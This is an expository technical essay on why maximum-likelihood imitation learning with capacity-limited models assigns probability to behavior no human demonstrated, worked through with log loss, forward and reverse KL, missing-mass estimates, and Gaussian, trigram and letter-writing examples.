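# Why imitation by limited models puts probability on behavior no human has shown

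## Copying people by maximum likelihood, and what counts as undemonstrated behavior

Imitation learning trains a program to act by copying recorded behavior, most often that of people. Robots learn this way from human operators, self-driving cars from drivers, and language models from text that people have written. The usual training method, maximum likelihood, picks the available model that makes the recorded behavior most probable. When the model is too limited to match people exactly, it gives some probability to behavior that no person shows. How much it gives matters for the common safety argument that a copy of a human never does what a human would not do.

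The word suggestions above a phone's keyboard are an everyday case. When a user types "see you", the phone might offer "later", "soon" and "tomorrow". *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google's keyboard gets its next-word predictions and automatic corrections from models that learn from many users' typing. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the word the user typed next, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that word slightly more probable.

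*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls the general method behavioral cloning. An engineer records situations and the action an expert took in each, then uses these pairs as ordinary training examples to fit a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions in situations. For a keyboard that predicts text, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out that the basic training of large language models is also a special case of behavioral cloning, where the action is the next token, a word or a piece of a word.

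### The demonstrator, the model class and log loss

The demonstrator is the person or people whose behavior the model copies, such as a crowd of typists for a predictive keyboard or a single operator for a robot. Demonstrators do not do the same thing every time, so the model has to copy a probability distribution, written P. If half of all messages continue "see you" with "later", 30% with "soon" and 20% with "tomorrow", those shares are P for that situation. A crowd's P pools everyone's habits, so it need not match those of any one member.

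A piece of behavior can also be long, such as a whole message or a drive across town. Its probability is then the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second step given the first, and so on through all H steps, where H is called the horizon.

A model with fixed parameters also defines a distribution, Q, which gives a probability to every possible behavior. Changing the parameters changes Q, and the model class is the set of all distributions that some setting of the parameters can produce. Training can only return a distribution in this class.

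The log loss of a model on an observed behavior x is −log Q(x), where Q(x) is the probability the model gave to x. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/1,000 gives about 10 bits, and zero gives an infinite loss. The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) also notes this heavy penalty on forecasts that put low probability on what then happens. Probability that the model puts on things nobody does raises the loss only by leaving less for what people do, so it adds comparatively little.

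Maximum likelihood chooses the model Q in the class that gives the largest product of the probabilities Q(x) over all the recordings. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the same model also has the smallest total log loss. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) state in *Locally Typical Sampling* that, equivalently, training a language model minimizes the cross-entropy between the model and the empirical distribution, which gives each text a probability equal to its share of the training data.

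### Log loss as entropy plus forward KL

Let the number of recordings grow without limit. The shares in the sample settle at P, and the average log loss settles at its expected value:

average log loss = Σ P(x) log (1/Q(x))

The sum runs over all behaviors x. Multiplying and dividing by P(x) inside the logarithm splits the expression in two:

Σ P(x) log (1/Q(x)) = Σ P(x) log (1/P(x)) + Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x))

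The first term on the right is the entropy of P, which measures how unpredictable the demonstrator is. It does not depend on the model Q. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q, written KL(P||Q) and called forward KL. It is the average of log(P/Q) over the demonstrator's behavior. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P.

In the keyboard example, the shares of 50%, 30% and 20% have an entropy of about 1.4855 bits. A crude model that gives each of the three words a probability of one third has an average log loss of log₂ 3, or 1.5850 bits. The difference, 0.0995 bits, is the forward KL, which is the only part of the loss that a better model can remove.

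*Proper local scoring rules* (2011) treats this split as one case of a general pattern. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Each proper rule has its own entropy and divergence, which sum to the expected score. For the logarithmic rule, these are Shannon's entropy and the KL divergence. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper, so if the model class contains P, P is the unique optimum. With unlimited data, a model fitted within that class would give no probability to anything the demonstrator never does.

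Real recordings are finite, but a weaker form of the result survives. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs* and the earlier *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) both treat log-loss cloning as maximum likelihood over whole trajectories and carry over the classical guarantees. Take a class of N distributions that contains P, and n independent recordings. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained Q then satisfies

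Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ) / n

The left side is the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Wherever P(x) is zero, the summand is Q(x), so the total probability that the model gives to things the demonstrator cannot do is no larger than the right side. For a class of a million distributions, 100,000 recordings and δ = 1%, the right side is less than 0.04%, and doubling the number of recordings halves it. The bound does not depend on the horizon H, so it is no weaker for long behavior than for short.

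### What "capacity-limited" means

All of this assumes that the class contains P. If it does not, the class is misspecified, or capacity-limited, and no setting of the parameters reproduces the demonstrator. As the data grows, training converges to the member of the class with the smallest forward KL, which is still an imperfect copy.

Whether a model class has enough capacity depends on the demonstrator it copies. A tiny model may be enough for a demonstrator with simple habits, but matching everything that people write can be beyond even an enormous one. Engineers often accept this shortfall for practical reasons. *An Embedded Deep Learning based Word Prediction* (2017) reports a phone keyboard model compressed to 7.40 megabytes so that it could answer within 10 milliseconds, and a model that small would not be expected to capture exactly how people write. Rohatgi and colleagues list other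 sources of mismatch. A weaker student model may have to copy a stronger teacher, or a policy may react only to the present moment while the person it copies acts on memory, as when a driver slows down because of a sign from a minute ago.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using a trigram model, a type dominant in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two before it. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". People continue the first with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". Both openings end in "out of", so every trigram model gives them the same distribution over the next word. If the openings are equally common, log loss is lowest when "her" and "his" each get probability one half. The model then continues the "She" opening with "his" half the time.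 The paper proves that no trigram model can have an error rate below one half on this pair. A larger corpus would not help, because the pronoun that determines the answer is outside the two-word window.

### Three senses of "never demonstrated"

A behavior can be undemonstrated in three ways. It may be absent from the sample because the demonstrator did not do it during the recording. It may be impossible for the demonstrator, so that P(x) is exactly zero. For example, an operator who steers a robot arm by hand cannot push a joint past its mechanical stop. Or it may be possible but have negligible probability. Nothing physically prevents a careful driver from turning into a wall on an empty road, but no realistic amount of observation would turn up a case.

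Strict impossibility is uncommon in human behavior and almost absent from text, since typing slips or random keystrokes can produce any string. Undemonstrated behavior therefore has to be defined mostly by negligible probability, but the low probability of a single item doesn't show that it is undemonstrated. Meister and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Any particular sequence of 100 flips has a probability of at most 0.6¹⁰⁰, about 7 in 10²³, yet every 100 flips produce one such sequence. Likewise, nearly every long sentence is extremely improbable on its own.

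The definition has to apply to sets of behaviors. The demonstrator's support is a set of behaviors that together carry almost all of P, say all but one part in a million. A model's off-support mass is the total probability it gives to everything outside that set. A faithful copy would also have an off-support mass of about one in a million, so a model is at fault when its off-support mass is far higher, whatever the probabilities of the individual behaviors. For long sequences, a well-known result in information theory gives a suitable set. If the source is stable over time, nearly all of its probability falls on sequences whose average log loss per symbol is close to the source's entropy per symbol. Meister and colleagues use the standard name for this collection, the typical set.

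A behavior's absence from the sample doesn't make it a mistake, because people constantly produce things that no record contains. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) illustrate this in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* with two sentences that probably nobody had written before. The first is "The East pond in Parc Lafontaine was filled to the brim with Diet Coke." The second is "Certain nak indicate liberationing among theorter codity voters vandalized." Any speaker of English would judge the first far more probable, and a good model of English should assign it a far higher probability. A model that gave both sentences zero probability would be a poor copy of English speakers, and one that gave both the same small probability would be little better.

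People often write sequences of words that do not appear even in a very large training corpus. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) built a searchable index of the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens, and looked up text from Reddit and scientific papers written after the Pile's cutoff date. In this later text, 5% of pairs of adjacent tokens, 98% of ten-token stretches and all hundred-token stretches did not occur anywhere in the Pile. Merrill and colleagues used later text because a quarter of the documents in the Pile's own held-out portion shared a stretch of 50 tokens with the training data, which suggests that duplicates had leaked between the two. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports an older count against a much smaller corpus, where 6% of word pairs and 31% of word triples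 in fresh human text were new. So absence from the training data hardly separates good behavior from bad for anything longer than a short phrase.

### Missing mass and the Good-Turing estimate

A good copy has to reserve some probability for behavior that the recordings lack, and the right amount has a name. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, define the missing mass as the total probability, under P, of everything that did not occur in a sample of t observations. It is the chance that the next observation will be new. A behavior with probability p escapes all t observations with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, so the expected missing mass is

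Σ p (1 − p)ᵗ

The sum shrinks toward zero as t grows, but it can shrink slowly when the demonstrator has many rare habits. For example, a shopkeeper might greet 90% of customers with the same phrase and the other 10% with 999 phrases used about equally often, each with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. After 10,000 recorded greetings, each rare phrase still has a 37% chance of being absent from the record. The expected missing mass is about 3.7%, so roughly one greeting in 27 will be new. Berend and Kontorovich prove that distributions of nearly this shape, with one heavy item and many equally light ones, have the largest expected missing mass once the sample is somewhat larger than the number of possible items.

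In practice P is unknown, so the formula can't be applied directly. The Good-Turing estimate needs only the sample. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be new by dividing the number of items that occur exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose someone has saved 20 emails from a colleague. Eight end with "Best", six with "Thanks", three with "Cheers", and one each with "Warmly", "Take care" and "Onwards". Three endings occur only once, so the estimated chance that the next email will end in a new way is 3/20, or 15%.

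To see why this works, suppose we pick one of the 20 emails at random. Its ending is missing from the other 19 exactly when the email is one of the three singletons, which happens 15% of the time. The next email will be compared with 20 emails instead of 19, so the chance that its ending is new should be about the same.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case squared error of the Good-Turing estimate between 0.608/n and 0.618/n for n observations. Taking the square root gives a typical worst-case error of about 18 percentage points for 20 emails and below one point for 10,000. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cites a related guarantee that, with high probability, the error is of the order of √(1/n) for any distribution. These are absolute errors, so if the true missing mass is one in a million, an estimate can be within a tenth of a point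 and still be wrong by a factor of hundreds. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that, without assumptions about P, no estimator gets the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass right for every distribution, however large the sample. Good-Turing can therefore show that novelty is common, but it is a weak way to prove that some kind of behavior is almost unheard of.

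Novelty is common in language. LeBrun and colleagues applied the estimate to part of OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, and found a substantial chance of encountering a new three-word sequence even after more than ten million observations.

Maximum likelihood by itself assigns nothing to this missing mass. If the model class contained every possible distribution, the best fit to a finite sample would match the sample's own frequencies: 40% "Best", 30% "Thanks", 15% "Cheers", 5% for each sign-off seen once, and zero for everything else. Such a model would have infinite loss the first time the colleague signed off in a new way. Kalai and colleagues make the same observation about text, where a model that recites random training documents makes no errors of its own but fails to model the distribution. Whatever makes a model generalize, whether a restricted class or some feature of training,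 also moves probability onto behavior absent from the sample.

### Four causes of probability on undemonstrated behavior

Some of it goes to places outside the demonstrator's support, and this can happen for four separate reasons.

One reason is the way models produce probabilities. At each step a typical neural network computes a score for every option, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. As *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) sets out, the probability of option i is

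exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the score of option i. Scores of 5, 2 and −3 give probabilities of about 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.03%. An exponential is never zero, so no option ever has a probability of exactly zero. *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (2018) adds that the softmax approaches zero only as the scores of the unwanted options fall toward minus infinity. The leftover can be tiny for each option and still add up: 50,000 tokens with a probability of one in ten million each make half a percent. Strictly speaking, this is already a limit on the model class, since no softmax model matches a P that contains exact zeros. It is a mild one, because large enough differences between scores bring the leftover as close to zero as anyone likes. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* proposes an output function that does reach exact zeros.

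Finite data is another cause. A model may have learned correctly how much probability belongs to unrecorded behavior but be unable to tell which unrecorded behavior is real. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with birthdays. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that never saw a person's birthday in training can only spread its probability over 365 days, of which 364 are wrong. Their analysis links the resulting error rate to the Good-Turing count. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a base model (a language model before any training beyond text prediction) to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. In their setup the training text contains only true statements, so the demonstrator never produces the false birthdays that the model gives. More recordings reduce this problem, but a richer model class does not help with a date that appears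 nowhere in the data.

The trigram model illustrates how a limited model class causes undemonstrated behavior. With unlimited text and perfect training, it would still write "out of his mind" about half of the women.

The last cause is unfinished optimization. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps and stops when the budget runs out or the loss on held-out data no longer falls, so the class may contain a much better model that the search did not reach. Kalai and colleagues describe a check that can expose some such cases. It takes the outputs to which the model gives more than a threshold probability and compares how often they occur in real data with how often the model produces them. If the two rates differ, scaling the probabilities of those outputs up or down would lower the loss, so either training has not reached a minimum or the class is too limited to allow even that simple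 rescaling. Agreement between the two rates proves much less, since a model that gives every possible output the same probability also passes.

The subject here is the limited class, because it is the one cause that neither more recordings nor longer training removes. An experimenter can't tell from a garbled sentence alone whether a narrow class, a thin corpus, an early stop or the softmax floor produced it. LeBrun and colleagues found too much probability on garbled text, but their central learner had the same architecture and size as the model that generated its training data. The target was therefore inside the class, so something other than limited capacity caused the excess. To attribute misplaced probability to a limited class, an experimenter has to vary the class while keeping the data and training effort fixed, or use a case such as the trigram, where the mathematics rules out every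 other explanation.

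## Why a limited model covers every mode and fills the space between

People often have several distinct ways of acting in the same situation, called modes. In a mixed crowd, for example, some people greet a stranger with a handshake and others with a bow, and hardly anyone does something in between. If no model in the class can reproduce the modes separately, maximum likelihood usually selects a model that covers them all and also gives probability to behavior that falls between them or mixes their parts. This results from the penalties for leaving out a mode and for putting probability where the demonstrator has none.

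Natural logarithms make the arithmetic simpler, so the losses below are in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

### The cost of leaving out a mode

The loss is infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything the demonstrator does, so a model with a finite loss must give every mode some probability. This property is usually called zero avoidance.

On its own, zero avoidance is a weak requirement, since one in a billion is also "some probability". The size of the penalty matters more. Suppose a mode makes up a share w of the demonstrator's behavior and the model gives it a total probability of q. Grouping all behavior into two outcomes, inside the mode and outside it, can never raise the KL divergence. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*. It follows that

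KL(P||Q) ≥ w log(w/q) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − q))

If the mode is half of what people do and the model gives it one chance in a million, the right side is about 6.2 nats, and every further tenfold cut in q adds another 1.15. If people show a habit only once in 10,000 cases, a model that gives it one chance in ten billion loses only about 0.0013 nats. So the pressure to cover common modes is strong, but the pressure to cover rare ones is very weak, and a limited model may drop a rare habit.

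### The cost of probability outside the support

The second cost has an exact formula. Suppose the demonstrator never acts outside a support S, and the model's off-support mass is e. Inside S, the model's probabilities add up to 1 − e. Dividing them by 1 − e gives a proper distribution on the support, written Q_S, so that Q(x) = (1 − e) Q_S(x) for every x in S. Putting this into the definition of forward KL gives

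KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / ((1 − e) Q_S(x)))

= Σ P(x) log (1/(1 − e)) + Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q_S(x))

= −log(1 − e) + KL(P||Q_S)

The last step holds because the probabilities P(x) sum to one. The first term is the penalty for the leak, and the second measures how badly the model fits the behavior that people do show. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses the same identity in its mathematical study of how a model loses old skills when it trains only on new data.

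For small leaks, −log(1 − e) is very close to e. A leak of 1% adds 0.01005 nats and a leak of 10% adds 0.105. Even a model that does something undemonstrated half of the time has a penalty of only 0.69 nats, or one bit. The term does not depend on where the leaked probability goes. For a keyboard model, a 1% chance of suggesting a harmless nonword and a 1% chance of suggesting a slur that no typist ever used add the same 0.01 nats. Ke and colleagues write that forward KL has "no explicit penalty for generating outlier samples", but the term −log(1 − e) is an implicit one.

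If a model invents behavior by giving 1% of its probability to nonsense, its loss rises by 0.01 nats. If it instead all but misses a mode that makes up 1% of human behavior, giving it a probability of one in a billion, its loss rises by 0.15 nats, about fifteen times as much. Giving that mode zero probability makes the loss infinite.

The second term of the identity is never negative, so the leak's cost cannot exceed the whole divergence. Rearranging −log(1 − e) ≤ KL(P||Q) gives an upper limit on the leak:

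e ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(P||Q))

A forward KL of 0.01 nats limits the leak to 1%, 0.1 nats to 9.5%, and 1 nat to 63%. But a large KL does not prove that a model leaks, because the model may give probability only to the right outputs but in the wrong proportions. The crude keyboard model that gave "later", "soon" and "tomorrow" one third each had a positive KL and no leak.

In practice, a support set leaves out a tiny part of the demonstrator's probability, perhaps one part in a million, but this hardly affects the result. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan give the exact decomposition for two regions that both carry some probability. If P puts one millionth of its probability outside the support and Q puts 1% there, the penalty for the leak changes by about a tenth of a percent.

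The bound uses the KL of the whole behavior, so it is loose for long behaviors. Training usually works step by step. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) show in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* that the behavioral cloning loss equals, up to a constant, the forward KL between the demonstrator's and the model's choice of action, averaged over the situations the demonstrator reached. These divergences add up over a sequence. An average of 0.01 nats per token becomes 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and the bound then allows a leak of up to 99.995%.

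### When a leak lowers the loss

Maximum likelihood penalizes a leak only through its effect on the model's total loss. Suppose model Q₀ has no leak and model Q₁ has a leak of e. By the identity, Q₁ has the lower loss exactly when it fits the demonstrated behavior better by more than −log(1 − e) nats. An improvement of 0.5 nats outweighs any leak below 39%, and 1 nat outweighs any leak below 63%. If the leak-free model misses a mode, its loss is infinite, so any model that covers every mode has a lower loss, however much it leaks.

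Ke and colleagues built a small example with three options, a, b and c. The expert picks a or b with equal probability and never picks c. Of the three policies in the class, A always picks a, B always picks b, and M picks a and b with a small probability ε each and c the rest of the time. Ke and colleagues calculated that forward KL is lowest for M.

Policy M picks c, which the expert never does, with probability 1 − 2ε. Its forward KL is −log(2ε), all of which comes from the probability it puts on c. With ε at 1%, M picks c 98% of the time and has a forward KL of 3.9 nats. Policies A and B only pick options the expert picks, but each misses half of the expert's behavior, so both have an infinite forward KL. Even if policy A picked b once in a million tries, its KL would be 6.2 nats, still well above M's.

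Such a class is artificial. Its only leak-free members always choose the same option, and an engineer would add a policy that flips a coin between a and b. Ordinary model classes also force such choices, but less obviously.

### One Gaussian for two modes

Suppose a person always sets a cup beside a small plate, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. Let x be the cup's position along the table's edge, measured from the plate's center in units of 5 centimeters. The distribution of x, P, is an equal mixture of two Gaussians (bell curves), N(−3, 0.25) and N(3, 0.25), where N(m, v) has mean m and variance v.

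The model class consists of all single Gaussians. The average log loss of N(m, v) is

½ log(2πv) + (average of (x − m)²) / (2v)

The loss is lowest when m is the average position, 0, for any value of v. The best v is then the average squared distance from 0, which is 9 from the squared distance between the plate and each mode plus 0.25 from the spread within each mode. The maximum-likelihood fit is therefore N(0, 9.25), which has a standard deviation of about 3.04 and peaks in the middle of the plate.

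The model sets the cup within 7.5 centimeters of the plate's center (|x| below 1.5) about 38% of the time, while the person does so 0.13% of the time. The probability that a model puts between the modes is called its bridge mass. Under the stricter definition of support, which leaves out only one part in a million of P, about 22% of the model's probability is off-support. About 14 points of this are in the gap between the modes, and about 7 are beyond them, where the cup is too far from the plate.

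This fit has a forward KL of 1.11 nats. By the identity, the 22% leak accounts for 0.25 nats, and the wrong shape within the support accounts for the remaining 0.87. At this KL, the upper bound on the leak is 67%, well above the actual 22%.

A person who wanted safe behavior might instead choose N(3, 0.25), which always puts the cup on the right and almost never does anything the demonstrator would not do. Its forward KL is 35 nats, because placements on the left are about twelve standard deviations from its center. If a program had to keep the center at 3 but could adjust the width, it would get the lowest loss by raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to about 4.3. The KL would then be 1.45 nats, but much of the probability would again be on and around the plate.

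Moving the modes apart increases the covering fit's advantage over the one-mode fit in forward KL, even though its samples get worse. For modes at distance d on either side of the center, each with standard deviation s, the covering fit has a forward KL of about ½ log(1 + d²/s²) − log 2, and the one-mode fit has about d²/s² − log 2. The first grows logarithmically with d and the second quadratically. If d were 30 instead of 3, the covering fit would have a KL of 3.4 nats and the one-mode fit about 3,600. At that distance, about 92% of the covering model's placements would be outside the demonstrator's support.

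### What more data does to a limited model

Recording more placements would not improve the fit. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), the econometrician Halbert White found that the maximum likelihood estimate still converges to a well-defined limit when the model class is misspecified. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later book *Estimation, Inference and Specification Analysis*, notes that some forms of misspecification prevent even convergence to the best approximation in KL divergence. The book sets out when a misspecified model still gives correct values for the quantities a researcher wants.

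The 1982 paper makes the same distinction, and the cup example illustrates it. The fitted Gaussian has exactly the right mean and variance, although no one places cups that way. A researcher who compared only the mean and variance would find no error.

White also warns that the standard statistical tests are invalid under misspecification, and supplies statistics that remain valid along with tests that can detect the misspecification. With 10,000 recorded placements, the usual formula for a Gaussian gives the estimated variance a standard error of 0.13. The true figure is 0.03, because the positions form two clusters away from the center instead of following a bell curve. As placements accumulate, the estimated variance would thus settle on 9.25 even faster than the usual formula implies, though the Gaussian would still be the wrong model.

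### Forward against reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two distributions changes which Gaussian is best. Reverse KL is

KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(x) log (Q(x)/P(x))

The average now runs over the model's own behavior. The ratio is infinite if the model does something the demonstrator never does, but omitting something the demonstrator does adds no term of its own. The two directions rank the two fits for the cup in opposite order.

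| Fit | Share with \|x\| below 1.5 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 9.25), covering both sides | 38% | 1.1 nats | 5.8 nats |
| N(3, 0.25), right side only | 0.13% | 35 nats | 0.69 nats |

Most of the difference comes from the center of the plate, where the model's density is about 11 million times the demonstrator's, so log(Q/P) is about 16 nats. Reverse KL weights this log ratio by the model's density, which is near its highest there, whereas forward KL weights by the demonstrator's density, which is almost zero.

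The one-sided fit has a reverse KL of 0.69 nats, or log 2, because it ignores one of two equally common modes. This value stays the same however far apart the modes are. With K equally common, well-separated modes, a model that copied only one would have a reverse KL of log K.

The terms for this contrast come from work on approximating complicated distributions with simple ones. In *Divergence measures and message passing*, Minka (2005) calls reverse KL "zero-forcing" because it forces Q to be zero wherever P is zero. He also calls forward KL "inclusive" and reverse KL "exclusive", terms he credits to Frey and colleagues (2000). The web note *Minimizing KL divergences* (2007) pairs "zero-forcing" with "zero-avoiding" for forward KL. By 2019, Ghasemipour and colleagues treated it as established that forward KL is "mode-covering" and reverse KL is "mode-seeking".

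Minka's paper treats forward and reverse KL as members of one family, the alpha-divergences, where α = 1 gives forward KL and α = 0 gives reverse KL. He fitted a single Gaussian to two modes, one tall and narrow and the other short and wide, for many values of α. As α decreased, the best fit changed smoothly from covering both modes to representing only the one with the larger total probability, and changed fastest around α = 0.5. He concludes that "None of the approximations is inherently superior", because the right choice depends on which features of P matter.

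Some tasks require a model that covers every mode. A physicist calculating an average over all the arrangements a group of particles can take needs every family of arrangements, but methods based on reverse KL can miss whole families. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains neural networks to sample these arrangements with an objective designed to approximate forward KL. If a model keeps putting a cup on the plate, though, its user would prefer one that always puts the cup on the right.

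Forward KL also has a practical advantage when copying from recordings. Models can be ranked by forward KL using only the recordings and the models' probabilities, since the average log loss gives the same ranking. Reverse KL also requires P(x), the probability that the demonstrator would do x, for the things the model does. Recordings don't contain this number, so engineers who train with reverse KL have to estimate it or ask the demonstrator. Ke and colleagues remark that, of the divergences they study, forward KL is the only one they can measure.

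### Strategies that consist of two parts

Bell curves are a special case, because positions on a table have a literal "between". Probability also leaks when behavior consists of separate choices that go together. Suppose an office writes three kinds of letter equally often. Letters to strangers open with "Dear Sir or Madam" and close with "Yours faithfully". Letters to clients open with "Dear Ms. Patel" and close with "Yours sincerely", and letters to colleagues open with "Hi" and close with "Cheers". Nobody mixes an opening from one kind with a closing from another. The model class contains every model that picks the opening and the closing independently.

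In general, let there be K equally common strategies, each with its own first part and its own second part. Write A for the model's distribution over first parts and B for its distribution over second parts. Each strategy has probability 1/K under P, and the model gives it the product of A and B, so

KL(P||Q) = −log K + (average of log 1/A) + (average of log 1/B)

Both averages run over the K strategies. Each is the log loss of a model on K equally common options, which reaches its minimum of log K when the model gives each option probability 1/K. The smallest possible forward KL is therefore −log K + log K + log K = log K.

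The best model gives each of the K² possible pairs a probability of 1/K². Only K of those pairs occur, so they get 1/K in total and the off-support mass is 1 − 1/K. In the office example, two letters in three would have an opening and a closing that do not belong together. With ten strategies the share is 90%, and with a hundred it is 99%.

The bound gives 1 − exp(−log K) = 1 − 1/K. It holds with equality because the model gives all the genuine pairs the same probability, as the demonstrator does, so removing the mismatched pairs and rescaling would recover the demonstrator's distribution. The model's openings, taken alone, are the right phrases in the right proportions, and so are its closings.

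The class does contain models with a smaller leak, but with two strategies they have a higher forward KL. Suppose the model picks each part from the first strategy with probability 1 − δ and from the second with probability δ. Mismatched pairs then have a total probability of 2δ(1 − δ), and the forward KL is −log(2δ(1 − δ)). At δ = ½ the leak is 50% and the KL is 0.69 nats. Lowering δ to 1% reduces the leak to about 2% and raises the KL to 3.92 nats. The smaller leak lowers the KL by 0.67 nats, but the second strategy now appears so rarely that the worse fit on genuine pairs raises it by 3.90.

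Minka works through a case in which the strategies are not equally common. Two variables always agree, taking the values (0, 0) a quarter of the time and (1, 1) the rest. The best independent model under forward KL gives (0, 0) probability 1/16, (1, 1) probability 9/16, and each mismatched pair 3/16. The leak is therefore 37.5%, less than the 43% that the bound allows at this KL of 0.56 nats. It is below the bound because part of the KL comes from a different error: the model makes (1, 1) nine times as common as (0, 0), when it should be three times as common. Under reverse KL, the best model puts all its probability on (1, 1), so it never produces a mismatch or the rarer matching pair.

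### Where the leaked probability goes

The model class determines where probability leaks. The loss alone does not draw it toward the middle of the plate or toward mismatched letters, because a leak of a given size raises the loss by the same amount wherever it lands. A Gaussian has a single hump, so its density between two points is never lower than at the lower of the two. If it is reasonably high at −3 and 3, it is also reasonably high everywhere between them. A model with independent parts can produce two openings and two closings only by also producing all their combinations. The trigram model leaks in the same way when it writes "out of his mind" about women.

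In each case, the model class cannot separate the undemonstrated behavior from demonstrated behavior because of what they have in common. The undemonstrated behavior may have an intermediate value, combine the same parts in a new way, or share the same recent words. A single Gaussian fitted to the cups also puts some probability beyond the modes, so the probability on undemonstrated behavior typically, but not always, falls between them.

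### When the class can separate the modes

The best model in a class can cover every mode without putting extra probability between them if the class includes models that keep the modes separate. Mixtures of two Gaussians include the cup-setter's exact distribution, so the best mixture has a forward KL of zero and puts the same tiny probability on the plate as the person does. For the letters, the model only needs to let the choice of closing depend on the opening.

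The same class, mixtures of two Gaussians, would be too limited for a person who put cups in three places equally often, at −6, 0 and 6. One component could fit one place precisely, but the other would have to cover the remaining two. Two thirds of the probability would be in a wide curve like the one above, and about a quarter of all cups would land near the midpoint between the two places it covers.

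Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove a stronger result for models that can separate their modes. Their model is a mixture of an old behavior, with weight β, and a new one, with weight 1 − β. Both components already have exactly the right shape, and the training data contain only the new behavior. They show that forward KL is zero at β = 0 and rises strictly with β, so its only minimum gives the old, undemonstrated behavior no probability. Apart from one explicit bound, the theorem holds for any two different distributions, not just Gaussians. The result is unwelcome if the model should keep an old skill, but useful if it should do only what the demonstrations show.

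They also examine two ways of keeping the old behavior. The first is to draw a fraction λ of the training data from it. The optimum is then β = λ, and the model keeps the old behavior because the training data contains it. The second is to leave the data alone and change the model so that a fixed share λ of its output always comes from the old behavior. Training then reduces β to zero, but the fixed share remains. This is the simplest form of a limited model class. Every model in the class produces the old behavior with probability at least λ, and the best one does so with probability exactly λ. For λ = 10%, the loss stays at least 0.105 nats above its ideal value however long training continues.

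Without such a floor, the leak can shrink toward zero, but only slowly. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan study a continuous version of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps, with β as a smooth function of an unbounded parameter. They find that β falls steadily toward zero but never reaches it in finite time. When the old and new behaviors do not overlap, β falls at a rate of β²(1 − β) in their equation, so it is roughly 1/t after a long time t. Getting from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as long as getting from 10% to 1%. A model that can separate its modes may therefore still show some undemonstrated behavior when training stops. Further training keeps reducing that behavior, but cannot do so for a single Gaussian or for the model with the fixed share.

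## Limited models of physical action

A driver steers around a tree, going left half the time and right half the time. Ke and colleagues use this case to show how behavioral cloning can produce an action the driver never took. They model the driver's choices as a single Gaussian of fixed width, and the Gaussian that makes the recorded turns most probable is centered on driving straight at the tree.

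The cup and the plate gave the same result, but in that example the Gaussian could widen to reach both sides. A Gaussian of fixed width can only shift its mean. Suppose drivers pass two meters to either side of the trunk, with a standard deviation of 30 centimeters, and the policy has the same fixed width. Its forward KL is 43.8 nats if it copies one of the two safe paths and 21.5 nats if it aims at the trunk. A policy fit by maximum likelihood therefore aims at the trunk, and 99.9% of its runs would pass within a meter of the trunk.

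Regression policies have the same problem. They output one action for each situation, and training usually minimizes the squared distance between that action and the recorded one. Squared error is the log loss of a fixed-width Gaussian up to constants, so the best single output is again the average of the two turns.

### Three divergences on small problems

Ke and colleagues tested whether a different training objective would avoid the tree. Besides forward and reverse KL, they considered the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which in its usual form averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their equal mixture. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains a policy against a classifier, which is trained to distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's. They show that this method minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, apart from one extra term.

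Their first test was the three-option problem with ε set to 0.28, so that policy M picks a and b 28% of the time each and c, which the expert never picks, the other 44%. These probabilities give the following values:

| Divergence | Policy A (always a) | Policy M (c 44% of the time) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.58 nats | M |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.22 nats | 0.18 nats | M |
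| Reverse KL | 0.69 nats | infinite | A |

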